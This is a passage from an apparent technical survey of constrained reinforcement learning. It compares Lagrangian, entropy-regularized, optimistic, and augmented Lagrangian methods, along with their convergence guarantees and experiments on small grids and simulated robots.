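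The proof first bounds the regret in the enlarged problem. Because the potentials cancel, this gives a bound of order √T on the sum of the regret and Φ(z) at the end of the run. Regret can be negative if the agent exceeds the constraint, but by duality an overrun of z can add only about λ\*z to the reward. Since Φ eventually rises with a slope of at least 2λ\*, a large overrun would increase Φ by more than it could reduce regret, so z must also be of order √T.

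The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to know the reward and cost functions, the slack κ, and two constants that describe how much the starting state matters under an optimal policy. It must also be able to get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The grid for z can have about 4T^(3/2) values, or 23 million for a run of 32,000 steps, and the computation grows as T^(5/2). When the paper tested a run of that length on a small problem, regret and violation both grew more slowly than T and were lower than with the authors' earlier primal-dual method. A table built on this grid is not practical for a robot with dozens of sensor readings, but a neural network can take λ as one more input.

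### Teams of agents

Several agents can share a budget if they agree on the multiplier. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024), agents that must divide tasks pass multipliers to one another over a network and use the multipliers' oscillations to take turns. A follow-up, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025), allows for unreliable connections. Each robot sends its neighbors, one bit at a time, information about which regions at least one robot has visited, and updates its own copy of the multipliers from what it receives.

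Lost or late messages make these copies drift apart. To stop the errors from accumulating, each update first scales the old multiplier by 1 − α. This also gradually erases the record of real deficits, so the guarantee for M regions allows the time spent in each to fall short of its target by up to √(αM). With six regions, limiting the shortfall to 5 percentage points requires an α of about 0.0004 or less. One can also raise the targets by the same margin. In simulations, five robots successfully patrolled six regions in every run.

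*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies the idea to buildings with solar panels and batteries that draw on a shared electricity grid. Average grid use must stay below 27% of peak demand, and each building must eventually meet its own demand. After each step, every building updates its multiplier from its own use and then moves it toward the average of its neighbors' multipliers.

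Without this averaging, the buildings stayed within the grid limit only by postponing more and more of their demand. With it, seven buildings met both requirements in all ten test runs, at an energy cost within 0.2% of that of a version with a single multiplier and complete information. Two policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with double the demand, took 27 minutes to train and then served networks of up to 1,000 agents.

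The paper also reports training 414 policies with fixed pairs of multipliers, one for the grid limit and one for unmet demand. Only seven kept to the grid limit without letting postponed demand grow indefinitely. Working fixed penalties can therefore be hard to find by search, but since seven pairs did work, this is not a problem in which every fixed penalty must fail. The shared multiplier in these experiments also settled instead of cycling.

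The guarantees for the robot and the building both assume that average costs or visit times change smoothly with the multipliers. In the two-action problem, the cost of the best policy jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 1, so the assumption fails at the point where a changing multiplier is most needed. A neural network can replace the jump with a steep slope, but then either the bound becomes very loose or the network approximates the best policy poorly near λ\*.

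The building method also requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, which excludes robots that can get in each other's way. A limit on average use does not prevent a brief peak, so it is the wrong constraint for equipment that a single overload would damage.

### Short episodes and decisions made once

All of these long-run methods depend on having time to correct an overrun. If the two-action choice occurs ten times and λ starts at 0 with η = 1, the agent takes action 1 four times, for a total cost of 4 against a budget of 3. If λ starts at λ\* = 1, the agent takes action 1 three times and meets the budget. With a discounted budget, later corrections only partly offset an early overrun, because earlier costs have more weight.

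An operator who runs many short episodes can carry λ over from each episode to the next. The average cost over episodes then approaches the budget, although individual episodes may be over or under it. For this to work, the operator must measure the cost after each episode, and λ must stay within the range used in training. In the building experiments without averaging, the multipliers of the two high-demand buildings rose to the top of that range and stayed there.

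Carrying λ over does not help if many machines act at the same time without communicating. Machines with the same policy and the same starting λ would all take action 1 in their first episode. If each machine makes the choice only once, there are no later episodes to correct this, and each must take action 1 with probability 0.3 to use a budget of 0.3 fully.

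## Training a single randomized policy (2022 to 2026)

In the two-action problem, many machines can all use one policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.3, without memory, messages or a changing multiplier. Such a policy is hard to train because at λ\* = 1 every probability p of taking action 1 gives the same penalized reward. Several recent algorithms change the objective or the updates so that the final policy from training (the last iterate) comes close to the constrained optimum.

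### An entropy bonus

One way to break the tie is to reward the agent for randomizing. The entropy of a choice between two actions is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest at p = 1/2. With a weight of τ on entropy, the agent maximizes

p(1 − λ) + τH(p).

The slope of this expression in p is 1 − λ + τ ln((1 − p)/p). Setting it to zero gives

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

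Every penalty now has exactly one best policy, and that policy is always randomized. The probability of action 1 no longer jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 1. It falls along an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for smaller τ:

| Penalty λ | Best p with τ = 0.01 | Best p with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0085 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 1.0185 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 1.0847 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |
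| 1.0947 | 0.0001 | 0.28 |

With τ = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 1.0085 gives the required probability p = 0.30, but raising the penalty by 0.01 cuts p to about 0.14. Near p = 0.3, p falls at a rate of 0.21/τ per unit of λ. To keep p within 0.02 of its target when τ = 0.01, λ must be accurate to within about 0.001.

A larger τ allows bigger errors in λ but can reduce the reward. The reward is unaffected in the two-action problem because the budget alone determines p. Suppose we add a third action with reward 0.2 and cost 0.25. At λ\* = 1, its reward minus penalty is −0.05, slightly less than for the other two, so the constrained optimum never uses it. With τ = 0.1 and a penalty chosen to meet the budget exactly, the agent takes this action 25% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 0.3 to 0.287. With τ = 0.01, it takes the action about 0.4% of the time and loses almost no reward.

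In longer problems, the agent collects the bonus at every step, discounted like the reward. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally, including later bonuses. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) shows that the bonus lowers the best achievable reward by at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.14, when the total reward could be as high as 10.

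This is consistent with the result that an MDP with reward r − λc has a deterministic optimal policy, because that result assumes a reward that depends only on the state and action. The bonus for taking action a in state s is −τ ln π(a | s), which also depends on the policy. At p = 0.3 and τ = 0.01, it is about 0.0120 for action 1 and 0.0036 for action 2. If those two numbers were constants in the reward function, the actions would tie again, each worth about 0.0036 at the penalty of 1.0085. The bonus holds p at 0.3 only because it shrinks for an action that the agent takes more often.

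### Minimizing a smooth dual function

With the bonus, the dual function of the two-action problem becomes

d(λ) = 0.3λ + τ ln(1 + exp((1 − λ)/τ)).

The smoothed dual function has no kink at λ = 1. Its slope is 0.3 − p, so it is lowest where the best policy has p = 0.3. Minimizing it therefore gives a multiplier with a single best policy, which meets the budget, whereas minimizing the original dual function gives λ\* but no way to choose among the tied policies.

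Ying and colleagues prove a general version for discounted problems with any number of budgets. If the dual value at some multiplier is within δ of the minimum, the best policy for that multiplier has reward and costs that differ from those of the regularized optimum by at most an amount proportional to √δ. Their algorithm has an inner loop that solves the entropy-regularized MDP for the current multipliers and an outer loop that moves the multipliers down the slope of the dual function. It needs on the order of 1/ε² policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the reward loss and the budget overrun below ε. With a single budget, bisection on the multiplier λ needs only on the order of log²(1/ε) updates.

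Both results assume coverage, meaning that every policy spends some minimum share of its time in every state. This holds if the process has a positive probability of starting in each state. The assumption can easily fail for a delivery robot that always starts from the same dock, since many policies would never take the robot to some parts of the building.

### Moving the policy and the multiplier together

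Solving the MDP again for each multiplier takes a lot of computation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time, with the same step size. Its first algorithm adds two terms to the Lagrangian, τ times the entropy and τλ²/2. The multiplier update moves λ to lower the Lagrangian, so the second term pulls λ toward zero. With both terms, only one pair of policy and multiplier is such that changing the policy alone can't raise the Lagrangian and changing the multiplier alone can't lower it. The algorithm converges to a neighborhood of that pair instead of circling around it.

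The pull on λ also biases the result, because the expected cost exceeds the budget by τλ where training settles. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.01, training settles at p = 0.31 instead of 0.3. Ding and colleagues suggest compensating by training with a slightly tighter budget. Here, a budget of 0.2899 would bring p back to 0.3. Their guarantee for this algorithm covers one budget and requires on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates.

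Their second algorithm doesn't change the objective, so it adds no bias to the result. An ordinary primal-dual method updates each variable using the other's current value, which makes the pair circle the solution. The "optimistic" version first takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then measures the gradient there and uses it for the real step. This updates each variable using an estimate of the other's next value, so the pair spirals in toward the solution. The number of updates grows only as log²(1/ε), but the constant in front depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. The proof also requires every state to be a possible starting state and all optimal policies to share the same state-visit frequencies.

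Ding and colleagues compared both algorithms with two older methods, using a step size of 0.1 for all four. The optimistic algorithm reached the highest reward, and the regularized one, with τ = 0.08, ended slightly lower. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and ended up violating the constraint. A method that damps the multiplier with techniques from control engineering didn't oscillate but reached a much lower reward. One step size may suit some methods better than others, so this comparison is better evidence about the oscillation than about how the methods rank.

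Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues also used optimistic updates in *ReLOAD* (2023). They proved that the last iterate converges for any number of budgets, but did not give a convergence rate. The version in their proof works on occupancy measures, and Lu and colleagues point out that it takes more computation than solving the linear program directly.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues returned to regularization in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) and extended it to several budgets. The hard part was bounding the overrun on each budget separately, because the standard argument doesn't apply once the Lagrangian has extra terms. Their guarantee is for episodes of fixed length and needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates.

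### Dual descent in October 2026

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues went back to the approach of Ying and colleagues, removed the coverage assumption and showed that the inner loop can be as short as a single step. With one budget, and restated in terms of cost, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with λ = 0 and choose an entropy weight τ, a multiplier step size β and a weight μ that pulls the multiplier toward zero.
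2. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc plus the entropy bonus, using K steps of natural policy gradient. With the step size in the theorems for short inner loops, each step gives action a in state s a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q now describes the current policy rather than the optimal one.
3. Evaluate the expected cost of the new policy.
4. Update λ ← (1 − βμ)λ + β(V_c(π) − B), and keep the result between 0 and a cap that is known to be high enough.
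5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds.
6. Hold λ fixed and run J more policy steps from the initial policy. The result is the policy to deploy.

Step 6 is close to finding the right multiplier and then solving a single penalized MDP, a shortcut that Szepesvári calls seriously flawed. It works here because the entropy bonus leaves only one solution.

Ying and colleagues needed coverage because they judged how close two policies were by the difference in their Lagrangian values, which does not measure how the policies differ in states that are never reached. Lu and colleagues bound how much the policy changes with λ in every state, visited or not. With one budget, if λ changes by Δ, the logarithm of each action probability in the regularized optimum changes by at most 2Δ/(τ(1 − γ)).

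The same bound explains why one policy step per round can be enough. If λ changes only slightly, the best policy also changes only slightly, so a policy that was nearly optimal needs only a small correction. Close to the optimum, each natural policy gradient step roughly squares the error. For γ = 0.9 and fixed λ, if the log-probabilities are off by at most 0.01, one step reduces the error to at most 9 × 0.01² = 0.0009, and a second step reduces it to less than 0.00001.

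To benefit from this, training has to start from a policy close to the best one for λ = 0, which takes a short warm-up. Training then takes on the order of 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) policy updates. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and about 2.2 for K = 4. Without the warm-up, the exponent proved for K = 1 is 5. These rates assume that the learner can calculate each policy's values exactly, and an appendix extends the analysis to estimated values.

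Lu and colleagues tested the method on the two-action problem with τ = μ = β = 0.01, 950 rounds of one policy step each, and 50 final steps. For a single decision, this run can be worked out by hand. The multiplier λ rises by about 0.007 per round at first, then slightly more slowly as p begins to fall, and passes 1 after about 147 rounds. After that, each round removes about a fifth of the remaining error in λ, and p settles near 0.31. The excess of 0.01 comes from μ, as in the regularized algorithm of Ding and colleagues. It is so small that the paper describes the method as converging to zero violation. The older primal-dual method kept oscillating in the same test.

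Because p responds steeply to λ, β can't be too large. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.01, each update near the solution would overshoot by more than the error it was correcting, and λ would oscillate again.

### A quadratic penalty on expected cost

The augmented Lagrangian breaks the tie without an entropy bonus. It is a classic method of constrained optimization, which Lu and colleagues adapted to constrained MDPs in May 2026. For one budget, the policy maximizes

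V_r(π) − (β/2) [max(0, V_c(π) − B + λ/β)]² + λ²/(2β),

where β is now the weight of the quadratic penalty. The last term doesn't depend on the policy. When the expected cost is at least λ/β below the budget, the penalty is zero and only reward matters.

In the two-action problem, as long as the solution is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes

p − (β/2)(p − 0.3 + λ/β)².

The slope in p is 1 − λ − β(p − 0.3), and setting it to zero gives

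p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/β.

At λ = 1 this is exactly 0.3, so there is a unique best policy and no bias. The solution is also much less sensitive to λ than with the entropy bonus. With β = 10, an error of 0.01 in λ changes p by 0.001, compared with about 0.2 for an entropy bonus with weight 0.01.

After each policy optimization, the method raises λ by β/2 times the overrun, with a correction when the policy is far under budget. In this example, that halves the distance between λ and 1 every time:

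| Round | λ | p with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.3002 |

A larger β brings p closer to 0.3 from the first round but makes the policy harder to optimize. A gradient step of size η on p multiplies the distance between p and the solution by |1 − ηβ|, so with β = 10 the error grows for any η above 0.2.

It is important that the penalty applies to the expected cost and not to the realized cost. The realized cost of a single choice is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared deviation from 0.3 is

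0.49p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.4p.

Expected cost is linear in p, the probability of choosing one option over another, so penalizing it gives an optimum at p = 0 or p = 1. The augmented Lagrangian squares the expected constraint violation, which produces a term in p². No fixed reward on states and actions can produce this term, because its expected total is always linear in the occupancy measure.

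During training, the algorithm can still use a reward at each step, but it has to recalculate that reward as the policy changes. The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is the same as for an ordinary MDP with reward r − wc, where

w = max(0, λ + β(V_c(π) − B)).

At p = 0.3 and λ = 1, the weight w is 1, so the two actions tie. With β = 10, w rises to 1.5 if p drifts up to 0.35, making action 1 worse, and falls to 0.5 if p drifts down to 0.25, making action 1 better. The effective penalty thus responds immediately to an overrun, much like the fast multiplier Szepesvári recommended, while λ changes slowly. Lu and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving MDPs, also does not apply when the reward depends on the policy.

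In longer problems, more than one policy can maximize the augmented Lagrangian, despite its quadratic term. But when the penalty is active, they all have the same expected cost and therefore the same expected reward, so it doesn't matter which one training produces.

A quadratic penalty without a multiplier gets close to the budget but does not meet it exactly. With λ fixed at 0, the solution above is p = 0.3 + 1/β, which is always over budget. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses such a penalty for agents that explore an environment by visiting its states and actions as evenly as possible. The constraint can limit average cost or keep the agent's behavior close to an expert's. The paper proves that, with a suitable penalty weight, the final policy can come within any chosen ε of both the best objective and the constraint.

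Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy of the augmented Lagrangian method comes within ε of the constrained optimum after on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Later rounds must be more accurate, so the number of policy steps in round t grows as t², and the total over all rounds is on the order of 1/ε⁶. The proof again requires every state to be a possible starting state.

### How the guarantees compare

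The table covers problems small enough that a policy can store a separate probability for each state and action. "Updates" is the order of the number of policy gradient evaluations, ignoring constants. The power rates also ignore logarithms.

| Method | Budgets | Updates | Needs coverage | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | any number | 1/ε² | yes | inner loop |
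| Ying and colleagues, bisection | one | log²(1/ε) | yes | inner loop |
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | one | 1/ε⁶ | disputed | minimum probability for every action |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | one | log²(1/ε) | yes | constant may be arbitrarily large |
| *ReLOAD* | any number | no rate | no | works on occupancy measures |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | any number | 1/ε¹⁰ | no | episodes of fixed length |
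| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | any number | 1/ε⁶ | yes | inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, K = 1 | any number | 1/ε^3.5 | no | warm-up |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, long inner loop | any number | 1/ε² | no | inner loop |

One entry is disputed because Ding and colleagues state that their regularized method doesn't need an exploratory starting distribution, but Lu and colleagues list it as requiring coverage. Lu and colleagues also give ln(1/ε) for the bisection method, although Ying and colleagues, who devised it, prove log²(1/ε).

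For ε = 0.01, the three powers 1/ε^3.5, 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε¹⁰ are 10⁷, 10¹² and 10²⁰. These are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, so they don't predict training times. In the two-action problem, for example, the October method gets within about 0.01 of the optimum in fewer than 200 rounds. Comparing what the proofs require is more useful. The October result is the first in this table to handle several budgets with an explicit rate for discounted problems and no coverage assumption.

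### From tables to features

Larger problems need a policy that generalizes across states. A log-linear policy scores each action with a weighted sum of features the designer has chosen, and makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training adjusts only the weights. Several of the guarantees extend to log-linear policies if the features are good enough.

How good the features must be varies a great deal. In their May paper, Lu and colleagues keep the rate of 1/ε⁶ if an approximation error, measured by how well the features can reproduce each ideal policy update, is at most on the order of ε¹⁶. (The corollary prints this as 1/ε¹⁶, but the proof requires ε¹⁶.) For ε = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁶, which almost amounts to assuming perfect features. Lu and colleagues list this dependence among their main limitations. Ding and colleagues require ε⁸ for a similar result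 with one budget.

The October paper requires an approximation error of ε⁴ and keeps the rate of 1/ε^3.5 for K = 1. It defines approximation error as the largest error in fitting the Q values, so the exponents are not directly comparable, but its condition seems much easier to meet. To control this error without a coverage assumption, the learner fits the Q values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, chosen in advance to represent the features well. For 100 features, 5,050 pairs are enough. The learner must be able to estimate values at those pairs, which is easy in a simulator that can start from any pair but may be impossible on a physical robot.

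None of these theorems covers a neural network that learns its own features.

### Experiments on small problems

Both 2026 papers use a grid called Constrained Cliff World, with 21 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In the May version, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling into a chasm incurs a cost of 1, and the expected discounted cost must not exceed 0.17. For each method, Lu and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the setting with the smallest loss of reward among those whose final policy exceeded the cost limit by at most 0.001.

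In May, the augmented Lagrangian method ran for 10 rounds of 100 policy steps with β = 10. It approached the optimum without noticeable oscillation, as did the methods of Ying and colleagues and the regularized method of Ding and colleagues. *ReLOAD* also reached the optimum after oscillating rapidly early on. The method from *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* did not, though its guarantee covers fixed-length episodes and this test used a discounted problem.

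In the October experiments, the new method with K = 1 converged faster than all of these, including the augmented Lagrangian. More careful tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because Lu and colleagues tried only four settings for the new method and 75 for the regularized method of Ding and colleagues. But the process started in every state with equal probability, which satisfies the coverage assumption. The experiments therefore don't show how the new method performs without that assumption, which is the case its theory was meant to add.

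The May paper also tested log-linear policies on the cliff world, with 60 features for the 84 state-action pairs. The augmented Lagrangian method reliably reached the optimum, while *ReLOAD* and the log-linear version of Ding and colleagues' method did poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used primal-dual method with no guarantee for its final policy, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian method.

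### Experiments with neural networks

For larger tests, Lu and colleagues used three simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of constrained control tasks. Each robot had to move while keeping a cost based on its velocity at or below 25 per episode. They combined the augmented Lagrangian with two policy optimizers, PPO and the more recent SPMA, and compared the results with PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Each method trained on ten million samples with five random seeds, and the final policy of each seed then ran for ten episodes. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost relative to the limit, with negative numbers meaning that the robot stayed below it:

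| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian with SPMA | 3202, −2.7 | 2933, −0.7 | 1687, −6.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian with PPO | 3043, +2.4 | 2934, −7.1 | 1644, −9.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3224, −5.0 | 3010, −7.7 | 1675, −6.6 |
| CPO | 3011, −11.3 | 2686, +6.2 | 1683, +3.9 |

Lu and colleagues describe their method as comparable to the established ones, which is fair. PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward on two of the three robots, and the SPMA version earned the most on the third, Hopper, by less than 1%. Both met the limit on all three.

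The paper's figures only partly support its further conclusion that the SPMA version satisfied the constraint most consistently. On HalfCheetah, CPO exceeded the limit by 68.6 at worst, and SPMA by 1.9. However, PPO-Lagrangian never exceeded the limit on Ant or HalfCheetah in these evaluations, while SPMA's worst results exceeded it on both. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by as much as 7.7, while SPMA always stayed under it.

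Lu and colleagues also slightly modified the usual versions of all the baselines by removing a scaling of the objective by the multiplier, which they considered a heuristic without theoretical support. They left out *ReLOAD* because its code for neural networks was not public.

Their algorithm also departed from its theory. They tuned the step size for λ separately, although the theorem ties it to β, and the SPMA version was quite sensitive to this choice. They also used a fixed ten policy updates per round, although the theorem requires increasing accuracy. The good results are therefore empirical findings about a practical algorithm similar to the one in the proof.

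The robots also choose from a continuous range of actions. As in the torque experiments of Tessler and colleagues, the boundary of achievable cost and reward may be curved, and the best policy may not need to randomize. A network that does well on these tasks has learned to respect a limit, but the tasks may never have required it to break the kind of tie these methods are designed for. The cliff world and the two-action problem do test tie-breaking, but with policies small enough to store in a table or describe with 60 features. The October paper reports no experiments with neural networks and leaves large control tasks to future work.
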